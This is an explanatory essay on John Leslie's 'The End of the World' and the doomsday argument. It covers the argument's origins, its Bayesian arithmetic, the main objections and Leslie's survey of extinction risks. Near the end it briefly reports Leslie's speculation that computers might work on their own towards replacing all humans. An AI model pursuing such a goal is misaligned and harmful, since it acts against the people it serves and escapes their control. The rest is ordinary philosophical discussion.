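# John Leslie's "The End of the World" and the doomsday argument

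## Leslie, his book and the calculation at its centre

The doomsday argument is probabilistic reasoning about how long humanity will last. People alive today come extraordinarily early in human history if it continues for millions of years, but at a fairly ordinary point if it ends within a few centuries. According to the argument, this difference is evidence that makes an early end more likely than the dangers alone would suggest. John Leslie, a Canadian philosopher at the University of Guelph in Ontario, was the first to set out the reasoning clearly in print, and he later built a book around it, *The End of the World: The Science and Ethics of Human Extinction* (1996).

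Leslie's work on cosmology led him to the subject of human extinction. In his first book, *Value and Existence* (1979), he defended the idea, which goes back to Plato, that perhaps the world exists because it ought to. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's short biography, *John Leslie, M.Litt. (Oxford), F.R.S.C*, work on that theme got him interested in fine-tuning, the apparent dependence of life on physical constants that lie within narrow ranges. In *Universes* (1989) he imagined a man who faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen and walks away unhurt. The man would not be there to wonder about his survival if they had hit him, but it still needs an explanation. Either this was the lucky case among many thousands of executions, or the marksmen meant to miss.

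Cosmologists discuss such cases using the anthropic principle, a term the astrophysicist Brandon Carter introduced in the early 1970s. Leslie (1996) explained the principle to newspaper readers in *The end is nigh*, a month before his book came out. Even if almost every place, time or universe were hostile to life, we would have to find ourselves in one of the exceptions, so an unusual location need not surprise us. But we should not think our location more unusual than our existence requires. Suppose 100,000 technological civilisations of about the same size arise during the life of the universe. If everybody in them believed they lived in the earliest one, only about one in 100,000 would be right. The doomsday argument applies the same caution to our place in human history.

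In *The End of the World*, Leslie (1996) combines the doomsday argument with a survey of dangers and a piece of moral philosophy. He spends two chapters on the ways humanity might die out and a third on judging the risks, which supplies a starting probability. His own was about 5% for extinction within five centuries, and the doomsday argument, which fills chapters 5 and 6, raised it to 40%. Chapter 4 is about why anyone should want human history to continue. Here he complained of philosophers who treat ethics as a way of reducing conflict between whatever people exist, and who conclude that the merely possible people of the future can have no right to be born. Without an answer to them, a high probability of extinction gives no reason to act.

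### Who found the argument, and when

Carter had the idea first, in the early 1980s, though accounts of the exact date differ a little. Lubbock's review of Leslie's book, *The Odds on Doomsday*, gives 1980, while Leslie's own "a dozen years ago", written in 1996, points to about 1984. Carter lectured on the argument but published almost nothing about it. The year 1983 often appears beside it because he published a related paper then, but when he discusses that paper in *Anthropic principle in cosmology* (2004), he stresses a different prediction, that observers like us will be rare even on planets as favourable as ours.

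Leslie heard rumours of Carter's reasoning from the physicist Frank Tipler and reconstructed it. He published his version in the *Bulletin of the Canadian Nuclear Society* in May 1989, under the title "Risking the World's End". Ćirković's annotated bibliography of scientific work on the far future, *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, lists it as the first exposition in print. Leslie followed it with articles in *The Philosophical Quarterly* (1990) and *Mind* (1992), and in November 1990 he read a paper to the Soviet Academy of Sciences in Leningrad. In their reply, *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (1994), Kopf, Krtouš and Page cite more than a dozen of his papers, along with a work in progress that still bore the 1989 title. They also report that, according to Leslie, Tipler named the argument, and that Carter objected to the word "doom".

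Two other physicists, Holger Nielsen and Richard Gott, developed their own versions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, dates Nielsen's to 1981. That looks like a mistake, since both Kopf and colleagues and Gott cite a Nielsen article from 1989, the year of Leslie's first article. Bostrom adds that Nielsen may have picked something up from Tipler, so it is not quite certain that he worked independently. Gott, a Princeton astrophysicist, published his version in *Nature* in May 1993. *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott, 1993) cites three of Leslie's articles as well as Nielsen's, so Gott knew of them by publication, though Leslie credited him with rediscovering the argument.

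### Ball 3

Leslie's version uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. A hypothesis's prior probability is the probability you give it before taking the evidence into account, and its posterior probability is the one you give it afterwards. You calculate the posteriors by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

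An urn makes this concrete. A fair coin decides whether you get an urn with 10 balls, numbered 1 to 10, or an urn with 100 balls, numbered 1 to 100. The urns look the same from outside. You draw one ball at random, and it is number 3. The chance of that was 1 in 10 with the small urn and 1 in 100 with the large one, so:

P(10 balls | ball 3) = (0.5 × 1/10) / (0.5 × 1/10 + 0.5 × 1/100) ≈ 0.91

Counting cases gives the same answer. In 2,000 repetitions you would get each urn about 1,000 times. You would draw ball 3 about 100 times from the small urn and about 10 times from the large one, so about 100 of the 110 draws of ball 3 would come from the small urn.

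Now suppose the coin is biased and produces the small urn only 5% of the time. In 2,000 repetitions you get the small urn 100 times and the large one 1,900 times, and ball 3 comes up about 10 times from the small urn and 19 times from the large one. The posterior probability of the small urn is then 10 in 29, or about 34%. The draw is still strong evidence for the small urn, but that urn was so unlikely to begin with that the large one remains more probable.

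### From balls to births

Your birth rank is your place in the order of all human births. Write N for the number of humans who will ever have lived by the time the species ends. If you may reason as though you were a random pick from all of them, which is the assumption that most of the dispute is about, then for every rank from 1 to N

P(rank | N) = 1/N

and for any rank above N the probability is zero. Leslie compared two hypotheses: Doom Soon, on which humanity dies out fairly soon, and Doom Delayed, on which it survives long enough for vastly more people to be born. Let Doom Soon mean a total of 200 billion humans and Doom Delayed a total of 20 trillion. These totals are illustrative, round numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Give Doom Soon a prior of 5%. Then:

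P(Doom Soon | rank) = (0.05 / 200 billion) / (0.05 / 200 billion + 0.95 / 20 trillion) ≈ 0.84

It is quicker to think in odds. A prior of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. One total is 100 times the other, so the evidence multiplies the odds by 100, and 100 to 19 is 84%. If Doom Delayed means only 2 trillion humans, the multiplier is 10 and the posterior is 34%, exactly as with the biased coin. Here is the posterior probability of Doom Soon, at 200 billion humans, for several priors and several sizes of the alternative:

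| Prior of Doom Soon | Doom Delayed = 2 trillion | Doom Delayed = 20 trillion | Doom Delayed = 200 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% | 98% |
| 20% | 71% | 96% | 99.6% |

The last column shows an uncomfortable result: the more people a long future would contain, the more strongly the argument counts against it, without limit. Ćirković gives the example of a humanity that spreads through the galaxy and totals 10<sup>18</sup> people. If the alternative is a Doom Soon total of 200 billion, the argument raises the probability of Doom Soon from one in a million to 83%.

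The exact birth rank doesn't affect the result as long as it is lower than both totals, just as ball 3 could have come from either urn. So it matters little that nobody knows the rank well. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* puts the number of births up to 2022 at about 117 billion, of whom nearly 7% were alive that year. Bostrom, writing two decades earlier, used 60 billion. There are no demographic data for more than 99% of the human past, and the Bureau's demographers start from two people in 190,000 BCE and assume steady growth within each period. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) describes a failed attempt to reproduce their method. The estimate does matter when a proposed total is close to it. Ćirković's Doom Soon was a total of 100 billion humans, which the Bureau's count already exceeds.

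### No date, and no answer without a prior

The calculation is in births, so converting it to years requires a forecast of birth rates. The Bureau's projections imply about 135 million births a year between 2022 and 2035. If that rate held, humanity would reach a total of 200 billion births in roughly 600 years and 20 trillion in about 147,000. But a much smaller humanity with a million births a year could take 83,000 years to have the 83 billion births remaining before 200 billion. Carter points out that a gradual and perhaps deliberate decline in population fits the reasoning as well as a catastrophe does. "Soon" is also imprecise. In Times Higher Education's *'Doom soon' scenarios* it means soon enough that colonisation of the galaxy has scarcely begun, which could well mean the next few centuries.

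Leslie was clear that the argument also needs a prior, which it then adjusts. Somebody who starts out very confident in a long future may still be fairly confident afterwards, and people can improve the odds by dealing with the dangers. The same procedure works with more than two hypotheses. One divides the prior of each possible total by that total, removes the totals we have already passed, and rescales the rest. Kopf and colleagues observe that the posteriors cannot be universally accepted because no priors are.

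They also worked out how much the result depends on the choice of prior. If the prior is proportional to 1/N<sup>s</sup>, up to some very distant upper limit, the effect of the doomsday argument depends on s. When s is above 2, large totals are so improbable that the expected number of humans is of the same order as the number already born, whether or not you apply the argument. When s is below 1, the expected number remains enormous even after you apply it. The argument turns the expectation of a long history into the expectation of a short one only when s is between 1 and 2. This range is narrower than the two-hypothesis examples suggest. Leslie's chapters on actual dangers therefore matter to the calculation, because they provide grounds for choosing a prior.

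### Gott's shortcut

Gott's version appears to need none of this. If there is nothing special about the moment at which you observe something, there is a 95% chance that the moment falls within the middle 95% of the thing's lifetime. At the start of that stretch, 1/40 of the lifetime has passed, and the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the end, 39/40 has passed, and the future is 1/39 as long as the past. So with 95% confidence, the future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. The corresponding 50% interval, from a third of the past to three times the past, gave it between about 3 and 24 more years, and it came down after 20. For a human species 200,000 years old, Gott calculated with 95% confidence a future of between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years.

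Counting births instead of years gives a much shorter estimate, because so many of the births are recent. Bischoff (2026) reports a calculation of this kind in *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years*, a *Scientific American* article of June 2026. If all human births are placed on a line from 0 to N, you have a 95% chance of lying beyond the first twentieth of it, so N is at most 20 times the 117 billion births so far, or 2.34 trillion. That leaves 2.22 trillion more births, which would take 17,100 years at about 130 million a year. The same one-sided rule applied to the 200,000 years of the species would have allowed another 3.8 million years. Gott's principle does not determine whether to count births or years. Bostrom prefers births, because a random human is more likely to live at a time when there are many humans.

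His main complaint is that Gott leaves out the prior. If you belong to a gang that is going to blow up Stonehenge tonight, you would be foolish to estimate the monument's future from its age, and we know a good deal about the threats to our own species too. Gott's answer, as Kopf and colleagues report it, was that he did have a prior, a deliberately vague one proportional to 1/N. This gives every tenfold range of totals the same weight, so that 1 to 10 trillion humans is as likely beforehand as 1,000 to 10,000 trillion. Multiplying this prior by the 1/N of the birth-rank rule gives 1/N<sup>2</sup>, so the chance of a final total more than k times the births so far is 1/k. Setting k to 20 gives the 5% behind the figure of 17,100 years, and setting it to a billion gives Gott's estimate of the chance that we will colonise the galaxy.

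So Leslie's method gives this interval for somebody who knows nothing about N except that it is positive. Anyone with views about nuclear war or asteroids will get a different result from the same birth rank. In the worked example above, the 5% prior for Doom Soon leaves a 16% chance of 20 trillion humans in total, far above the 2026 calculation's 95% confidence limit.

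## Whether you may treat yourself as a random human

The 1/N rule is obvious for a ball drawn from a well-shaken urn, but applying it to a person's birth rank needs an argument. Leslie relied on a rather loose principle, that unless you have evidence to the contrary, you should prefer to think of your position as "fairly typical rather than highly untypical". Bostrom later replaced it with the self-sampling assumption, the rule that you should reason as if you were picked at random from your reference class, which is all the observers of your kind who ever exist.

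"Typical" is also a misleading word, as Mark Greenberg pointed out in his 1999 review of Leslie's book for the London Review of Books. If an urn holds either 20 names or 40, and yours comes out twentieth, that favours 20 names, even though twentieth is an ordinary place among 40. The inference depends on how probable your position is under each hypothesis, not on whether it is early.

### Three emeralds and five thousand

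Leslie's best-known defence is a thought experiment in which three people are each given an emerald. Several centuries later, when a completely different set of people is alive, 5,000 people each receive one. You have an emerald and know the plan, but you don't know which century you are in. If every recipient bet on the earlier century, three would win and 5,000 would lose, so the sensible bet is the later one. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, gives the implied probability of being in the later century as 5,000/5,003, or 99.94%.

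Bostrom observes in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, another chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, that Leslie meant the emeralds as an answer to one particular objection and never stated the general rule. But the case shows that people who live centuries apart can belong to the same pool. In a companion case, somebody plans to rear three humans of one sex in one century and 5,000 of the other sex in another. If you are one of them and know you are female, you should conclude that the large batch was almost certainly the female one. Leslie warns against replying that your genes are female, so you would have found yourself female either way. If everyone in the experiment bet that their own sex was the numerous one, 5,000 would be right and three would be wrong.

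In both cases the total is 5,003 people whatever happens, whereas Doom Soon and Doom Delayed imply different totals. Bostrom's incubator case is closer to the doomsday argument. A machine tosses a fair coin and creates either one man, with a black beard, or two men, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. They wake in the dark. If you found that your beard was white, you would know there were two of you. So to be coherent, you have to count a black beard as at least slight evidence against there being two. Under the self-sampling assumption, finding a black beard raises the probability that you are alone from 1/2 to 2/3.

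The bearded man can easily imagine the moment before the lights came on, but to apply the same reasoning to doomsday, you would have to imagine knowing everything relevant about nuclear weapons and asteroids while having no idea of your birth rank. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom tried to construct such a state of ignorance by supposing that we might be one of a million intelligent species, so that none of us knew our rank among all observers. He concluded that the attempt failed because we would still know our rank among humans. Anyone who doesn't already find the 1/N rule compelling can therefore resist it here.

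### Nobody drew lots

Greenberg thinks the comparison with the urn is wrong. Drawing ball 3 is evidence for the ten-ball urn only if every ball in the urn was equally likely to be drawn. If balls 11 to 100 were heavy and always sank out of reach, you would be as likely to draw ball 3 from the large urn as from the small one. The small urn must also be certain to contain ball 3. Suppose it instead holds ten balls picked at random from those numbered 1 to 100. Ball 3 then has a 1 in 10 chance of being in the small urn and, if it is there, a 1 in 10 chance of being drawn. The overall chance is 1 in 100, the same as for the large urn, so drawing ball 3 is not evidence for either urn.

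He argues that humans cannot meet both requirements at once. With the earlier totals of 200 billion people for Doom Soon and 20 trillion for Doom Delayed, a person picked at random from the 20 trillion has a 99% chance of being born too late to exist under Doom Soon. You could instead suppose that the first 200 billion people are the same under both hypotheses and that you are one of them, which guarantees that you exist either way. But then you would also have the same birth rank either way, so your rank could not favour either hypothesis.

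According to Greenberg, Leslie replied that the only relevant probability is that of finding yourself in the 20th century *given* that you were born human. When Greenberg pressed him in a public exchange, Leslie insisted that we need consider only the actual course of history, in which you definitely exist. He argued that a vast number of later people would make you exceptionally early even if you could not have been born later. Greenberg thinks this begs the question, because if your position was certain all along, calling it improbably early amounts to assuming that most humans do not live in the future.

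Bostrom (2001) gave a better answer in *A Critical Look at Mark Greenberg's attempted refutation of the Doomsday argument*, arguing that Greenberg confuses objective chance with rational credence, meaning how confident you ought to be. Bostrom agrees that you did not have an equal chance of being born at every rank, and he doubts that any well-defined chance exists. But you can have a reasonable credence without one. Suppose you are one of 100 prisoners in 100 cells, of which 90 are blue on the outside and ten are red. If you know nothing else, you should be 90% confident that your cell is blue, even if everybody has been in the same cell since birth. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, also hold that the sampling need not be literal. They compare it to the Monty Hall problem, in which you give each of three doors a probability of 1/3 without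 believing that anybody placed the prize by a random process.

The philosopher Elliott Sober would not accept this. In *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument* (2003), he says he thinks a sampling model is legitimate only where there is a real chance process, and that whether there is one is an empirical question. He argues that the model predicts that the organisations you joined earliest in life should tend to fold first. He sees no such tendency, though he relies on common experience and has no data.

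Bostrom's distinction removes the need for a lottery, but it answers the other half of Greenberg's objection less well. One can restate that half in terms of credence: why should you be equally confident of existing whether 200 billion or 20 trillion people ever live?

### Whether existing at all favours a larger humanity

One objection to the doomsday argument relies on the self-indication assumption, the rule that your own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. According to Bostrom's annotated *Preprint archive*, Dennis Dieks was probably the first to use this assumption against the argument, though he didn't show that its effect exactly cancels the argument's shift towards fewer humans. Kopf and colleagues proved that it does. Olum (2000) then defended the assumption at length in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*.

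The cancellation is easy to follow in odds. Start with Doom Soon at 5% and let Doom Delayed contain 100 times as many people:

| Step | Doom Soon : Doom Delayed |
|---|---|
| Prior odds | 5 : 95 |
| You exist, which is 100 times as likely under Doom Delayed | 5 : 9,500 |
| You have your birth rank, which is 100 times less likely under Doom Delayed | 5 : 95 |

So the probability of Doom Soon is 5% again, where the doomsday argument alone gave 84%. In general,

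P(N | rank) ∝ P(N) × N × 1/N = P(N)

for every total N that we have not already passed. Greenberg's urn with any ten balls in it works in the same way. Kopf and colleagues use two roads, one with many more houses than the other. A house chosen at random from all of them is probably on the long road. But if you then learn that it is the third from the north end, the roads become equally likely, since each has exactly one such house.

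Olum used a thought experiment to look for where the two sides disagree. An experimenter tosses a fair coin to decide whether to put ten or a thousand people from a large pool of volunteers into numbered rooms, and you find yourself in one of the first ten. If she picked everyone at random, your being chosen makes it 99% likely that there are a thousand people, but your low room number brings that probability back down to 50%. If she had promised you a place beforehand, being chosen is no evidence either way, and your low number makes it 99% likely that there are only ten. The doomsday argument requires you to reason as if you had been promised a place. Olum objects that at most nine other people could have been promised a place on the same terms. If there are a thousand people, the remaining 990 cannot reason as you do, although nothing about their situation seems to set them apart from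 you.

Leslie had already considered this objection, and Kopf and colleagues quote his answer. In an ordinary lottery you exist whether or not you get a ticket, so having one may suggest that there were many. But Leslie says we were never "immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming embodied", whose chances would improve with the number of bodies. Burock draws a similar distinction using wolves. If a pack of five and a pack of ten both live in a forest, a wolf you happen to spot probably belongs to the larger pack. But if there is only one pack, of five or ten, and somebody was going to show you a wolf whatever its size, you learn nothing about the size from seeing the wolf. There is only one human history, which favours Leslie, but he and Olum disagree about whether you were going to be in it whatever its size.

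Leslie also had an astronomical counterexample to the self-indication assumption. Marochnik proposed that planets form only around stars at a particular distance from the centre of the galaxy, and the Sun turns out to lie close to that distance, which surely supports his theory. But if you accept the assumption, you should have started out heavily favouring a rival theory with planets everywhere, because it has far more observers. The Sun's position then only brings the two theories back to where they stood before you counted observers. Olum admits that this is quite counterintuitive, but accepts it.

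Olum also accepts the conclusion of Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" case, with a reservation. In the case, physicists have narrowed the field to two theories of the universe that they find about equally credible, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run an experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, since the larger universe is already a trillion times more probable. Most of the resistance to the self-indication assumption comes from cases like this. Olum thinks the philosopher is right if the theories really are equally likely before one counts observers, but he suggests that they may not be, and that a theory may deserve less credence in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes. The experiment would then still be worth running. Extending this idea to human history would be awkward, though,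 because a prior that falls in proportion to N restores the shift Olum wanted to cancel. In a 2003 reply, Bostrom and Ćirković judged his defence of the assumption unsuccessful.

Leslie's position is awkward too, because he supported the emerald bet by counting winners and losers, and the same method goes against him when the number of people is itself in doubt, as it is with doomsday. Suppose Olum's coin is tossed many times, filling ten rooms on about half the tosses and a thousand on the rest. Among all the people who find themselves in the first ten rooms, half are in small groups and half in large ones, so they should bet at even odds. Leslie saw this and replied that in such cases we must give up the idea that probabilities follow the bets that would win most over endless repetitions. He may be right, since human history happens once, but the emerald case then seems less decisive. Rejecting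 the self-indication assumption doesn't oblige anyone to accept the doomsday argument, and Bostrom rejects both.

### Who counts as human

Olum describes a variant of the coin toss in which God creates either ten humans, or the same ten humans and 990 chimpanzees. You are one of the humans. If you use the self-sampling assumption alone, and chimpanzees belong to your reference class, you should be 99% sure that God created only the ten humans. If chimpanzees don't belong, the probability stays at 50%. So the answer depends on the mental capacities of chimpanzees, even though you know you aren't a chimpanzee. With the self-indication assumption, the probability is 50% in either case.

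The same difficulty arises if our descendants are intelligent machines, or human minds uploaded to computers. If they count, a long future full of them would make us extraordinarily early, so the argument is strong evidence against such a future. If they don't, they are as irrelevant to the calculation as rocks, which Bostrom excludes. The argument then limits only the number of humans proper, who might be replaced by something else rather than killed in a catastrophe. In an email to the economist Robin Hanson, Bostrom (1998) said this reading was probably viable, but bad news for anyone hoping to survive personally into a posthuman world. He later listed superintelligent computers and posthumans as borderline cases, and remarked that perhaps no intellect can be too smart to qualify. Counting extraterrestrials as well can undo the argument, because if there are many civilisations, some brief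 and some long, you should expect to find yourself in a long one.

Leslie thought that "perhaps nothing too much hangs on it". The next few centuries would be heavily populated if nothing went wrong, and he saw little chance that anyone would transfer human thought processes to machines in that time in a way that led people to call the machines human. Bostrom replied in 2002 that many people who had thought seriously about the matter expected machines with human-level thought before 2050. More generally, Leslie answered that you may choose the class to suit your question. If you want to know about the future of two-armed humans, you can count only those, and if you want to include descendants with three arms or godlike intelligence, you can count them too.

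The freedom to choose a reference class means that the doomsday argument can give different probabilities for the same event. Bostrom's example of a reference class is the people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA. Suppose that this group will last exactly as long as humanity, and that you give a 25% probability to extinction before 2100. If survival would multiply the number of humans who ever live by 10, the doomsday argument raises the 25% to 77%. If survival would multiply the number who know about Crick and Watson by 1,000, it raises the 25% to 99.7%. (The multipliers are invented, but any two different ones would give different probabilities.) Leslie, following a suggestion of Carter's, said that you should adjust the prior to suit the class. But the prior is supposed to express what you know about the dangers, and that doesn't change when you count different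 people.

Brewer and colleagues argue that the problem is only apparent. For an imagined reasoner, Alice, they calculate the joint probability that somebody with exactly her memories exists and that she is the one selected. Alice's description includes her birth rank *k*, so only one place in history could be hers, and extra people after her don't make her existence any likelier. For a total of N *Homo sapiens*, the result is proportional to 1/N if N is at least *k* and zero otherwise, which agrees with the self-sampling assumption. Alice can also ask about the whole genus *Homo*, which includes Neanderthals and other extinct relatives. The result is then proportional to 1/N for that larger total, and her birth rank, if she knows it, is higher. The two results differ by a factor equal to the fraction of *Homo* that is *Homo sapiens*. Brewer and colleagues treat this fraction as another unknown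 and conclude that the choice of class doesn't affect substantive conclusions, provided the class is large enough for the question.

That works well for Neanderthals, who are all in the past. It is less reassuring for machine successors, because the human share may be smaller the longer and more populous the future is. One would need a joint prior over that share and the future's length and population, and much of the old disagreement about who counts would become a disagreement about that prior. Brewer and colleagues offer intuitive arguments for their conclusion and leave the formal theory to a later paper.

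### If the future is not yet settled

The urn already contains either 10 balls or 100 when you reach into it. But if indeterminism is true, and the present state of the world does not fix the future, there may not yet be a fact about how many humans will live. Leslie accepted in his book that radical indeterminism would weaken his argument. Olum suspects that the problem is timing. An experimenter who has to fill the first ten rooms before a truly random coin lands cannot give you an equal chance of being in each of the thousand rooms, because she doesn't yet know whether she will need the rest.

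In Olum's example, a gambler is about to throw fair dice. If she wins, she will spend the money on space colonies, which will greatly increase the number of people who ever live. By doomsday reasoning, she should expect to lose. If the bet is even and winning means 20 trillion humans instead of 200 billion, her chance of winning falls from 50% to about 1%. This is hard to believe about dice that nobody has thrown yet. Olum takes the case as a reason to reject the doomsday argument outright. Leslie's concession is more limited, since the argument keeps some force to the extent that our fate is already settled. Bostrom does not accept that indeterminism weakens the argument, but he addresses the point only in a footnote.

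The concession affects Leslie's own figures. The rise from 5% to 40% in the risk of extinction within five centuries comes from his February 1996 newspaper article, whereas the book has 30%, according to Smith (1998), in *John Leslie, The End Of The World*. Leslie told Smith privately that the 30% already took the doomsday argument into account, and was no higher because he thought the universe might well be significantly indeterministic. Neither Smith's note nor the article explains the difference between 30% and 40%.

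Both figures are far below what the argument gives at full strength. In the article, Leslie contrasted an early extinction, in which about one in ten of all humans would be alive at the same time as you, with a longer history, in which perhaps one in 10,000 would be. Multiplying the prior odds by the resulting factor of 1,000 raises a probability of 5% to 98%. A factor of only about 13 would raise it to 40%, and a factor of about 8 would raise it to 30%. If indeterminism explains why Leslie stopped at 30%, it removed most of the argument's effect, and he had no formula for how much it should remove.

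Leslie's later statements are more cautious. Leslie (1999), in *Risking human extinction*, thought that humans might well have a good chance of surviving the next five centuries despite Carter's argument. By 2008 he had his own reason to want a way round the argument, because he had defended the possibility of an infinitely long afterlife, in which all of us would be at an extremely early stage. Leslie (2008), in *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument*, suggested that such reasoning may not support a strongly pessimistic conclusion in a non-deterministic world, and that it may break down for infinite sequences of experiences. Leslie (2010), in *The risk that humans will soon be extinct*, conceded that people disagree about how to apply the principle behind the argument. He still thought it safe to conclude that humanity's chances of colonising the galaxy "cannot be high", which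 would be true whether humans stayed on Earth for another 10,000 years or died out in the next century.

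## The dangers Leslie listed, and what he said about computers

Leslie based his prior on his survey of dangers. Ronald Bracewell, an electrical engineer at Stanford, set out the catalogue when he reviewed the book in Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996). His list has 27 entries in four groups:

| Group | Dangers |
|---|---|
| Already well recognised | Nuclear, biological and chemical warfare; destruction of the ozone layer; the greenhouse effect; poisoning by pollution; disease |
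| Often unrecognised, natural | Volcanic eruptions; asteroids and comets; an extreme ice age caused by an interstellar cloud; a nearby supernova; other massive astronomical explosions; the unpredictable breakdown of a complex system; something unknown |
| Often unrecognised, man-made | Unwillingness to rear children; genetic engineering; nanotechnology; computers; failure of some other technology that had become crucial to survival; a new big bang in the laboratory; an all-destroying phase transition; annihilation by extraterrestrials; something unknown |
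| From philosophy | Threats associated with religions; Schopenhauerian pessimism; negative utilitarianism; the prisoner's dilemma |

Most of these dangers could kill a great many people without killing everybody. Leslie pointed out that when the disease myxomatosis first reached Australia, it killed all but two in every 1,000 infected rabbits. If a disease that deadly had infected every human in 1996, more than 11 million people would still have survived. Bracewell raised a similar doubt about chemical pollution, since people in thinly populated regions might escape it. Leslie answered that some kinds of pollution have global effects. He was especially worried that damage to the ozone layer would harm ocean plankton, on which the health of the whole planet depends.

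Runaway greenhouse warming would be global too. As land and continental shelves warm, they could release huge amounts of methane, which Leslie said warms about 30 times as much as carbon dioxide, molecule for molecule. The methane would cause more warming, which would release more methane. But this loop doesn't have to run away. If each degree of warming released enough methane to add another half a degree, an initial rise of one degree would grow to only two (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on). Warming runs away only if the steps don't shrink, and Leslie's article gave no figures to show that they would fail to shrink.

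Leslie's list also includes a phase transition. Physicists have suggested that a field fills all of space and may not be in its lowest possible energy state. Leslie compared it to a ball trapped in a hollow on a hillside, which can't roll down to the valley without a violent shove. A future particle accelerator might jolt the field into its lowest state inside a tiny bubble. The bubble would then expand at nearly the speed of light, destroy the galaxy and keep going.

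The usual argument that accelerators are safe is that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have collided for billions of years without setting off anything of the kind. Leslie replied that even head-on collisions between cosmic rays have not reached the energy required, while some physicists expected accelerators to reach it within two centuries. The reviewer John Reilly (1998), in *The Long View*, called the danger chimerical but didn't explain the physics. Even on Leslie's account, the danger comes from machines that nobody can yet build, so it adds little to the risk in the next few decades.

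Other entries are much less dramatic. Reilly reports Leslie's claim that humanity would be extinct by 2400 if the whole world had Germany's birth rate. This looks like an exaggeration. German women were having about 1.3 children each in the mid-1990s, so each generation would be a little under two-thirds the size of the one before. After four centuries, roughly ten million people would still be left. Leslie also worried about rapid population growth and wrote that the world's population could double in as little as 35 years, though Bracewell's figure of 1.4% growth a year implies about 50.

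### Adding up the risks

Leslie called his 5% a "guesstimate", though one based on the dangers he had surveyed. He reached the book's final figure in much the same way, writing that he was inclined to call the chance of surviving five centuries "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 per cent". Bracewell found this a relief after so many gloomy assessments, but he objected that Leslie had declined to combine the separate risks mathematically on the grounds that the total could not exceed 100%.

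That is a reason not to add the risks together, but there is a standard way to combine them that never exceeds 100%. If the dangers are independent and have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then:

P(extinction) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The formula gives a combined risk of 89% for ten dangers of 20% each, whereas adding them would give 200%. Bracewell wanted Leslie to go further and calculate the combined risk year by year, then express it as a life expectancy, as actuaries do. If the yearly risk is constant, a 5% risk over five centuries corresponds to an expected future of about 9,700 years, and a 30% risk to about 1,400 years.

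Leslie could also have used the formula to check his total against the risks from individual entries. If all 27 entries were independent and equally dangerous, a total of 5% would give each a probability of about 0.2% over five centuries. It is hard to tell whether he would have accepted a probability that low for nuclear or biological warfare.

Bracewell's comparison with actuaries is a little unfair, though, because actuaries can use records of millions of deaths, and there are no such records for human extinction. The dangers also aren't independent, since a nuclear war could damage the ozone layer and leave the survivors more vulnerable to disease. Nobody can estimate the probability of "something unknown" from data. A calculation would have made Leslie's reasoning easier to check, but the inputs would still have been guesses.

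The doomsday argument doesn't help rank the dangers either. If two of them would end human history after about the same total number of births, the argument raises the probability of both by the same factor. So Leslie's view that computers were an especially pressing danger depends entirely on what he said about them.

### Four ways computers could end human history

Leslie came to the subject in his 1996 article through nanotechnology, the use of tiny machines that could make all sorts of things, including copies of themselves. In a "grey goo calamity", such machines would multiply out of control. Marvin Minsky (1994), one of the founders of artificial intelligence, calculated in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* that if a machine took a week to copy itself, there could be a billion copies in less than a year (after 30 doublings). He wanted people to be careful with anything that can reproduce.

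Leslie thought that grey goo was probably two or three centuries away. In the near future, he wrote, the main threat came from full-sized computers, not the miniature ones inside nanomachines. He was comparing two sizes of computer, so it would be a stretch to conclude that he thought computers more dangerous than nuclear war. He then mentioned several quite different problems in quick succession.

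One danger is that computers control nuclear weapons, to a degree that governments keep secret. Leslie had already said that the danger of accidental war might be higher than ever. A simple fault or false alarm could be enough to start one, even if the computers aren't intelligent.

Another danger is that computers run increasingly important information systems, which might break down catastrophically. The philosopher Quentin Smith, who had criticised Leslie, records that Leslie later referred him in private correspondence to a September 1996 magazine report about the millennium bug, the fear that software which stored years as two digits would fail in 2000. The most extreme forecasts were that 45,000 mainframes would crash and paralyse whole societies, and the US Defense Department had warned that some weapon systems could run out of control. None of this happened, but governments and companies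 had spent a great deal on repairs by then, so the outcome is weak evidence of how fragile the systems were. Even a failure that paralysed whole societies would cause human extinction only if people depended on computers so completely that they could not feed themselves without them.

Leslie's remaining two routes involve intelligent machines. He wrote that people working on artificial intelligence often expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century. Several suggested that it might be a good thing if computers replaced all of us, since they could be happier, longer-lived and smarter. At least one expert had announced that he was working towards this, and Leslie added that the computers might soon be working towards it themselves. He named none of these people in the article. When he listed the threats again in his 1999 essay, the abstract mentioned only one involving full-sized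 computers, which was that they might replace humans entirely, "as some people think would be desirable".

So the possibility that people would deliberately choose machines as their successors came to represent the whole danger from computers. Unlike an asteroid impact, or almost any other danger in Leslie's catalogue, this was an outcome that respected researchers were looking forward to.

### Mind children

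Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was the best known of them. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and said that this was not oblivion. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) started from the retina, the part of the human nervous system that scientists understood best. He estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations a second to match it and, by extrapolation, ten trillion to match a whole brain. Since machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, he expected computers to be powerful enough within fifty years. He predicted that robots would have the mental capacity of reptiles in the first decade of the new century, then of mammals, then of primates, and would reason like humans in the 2030s.

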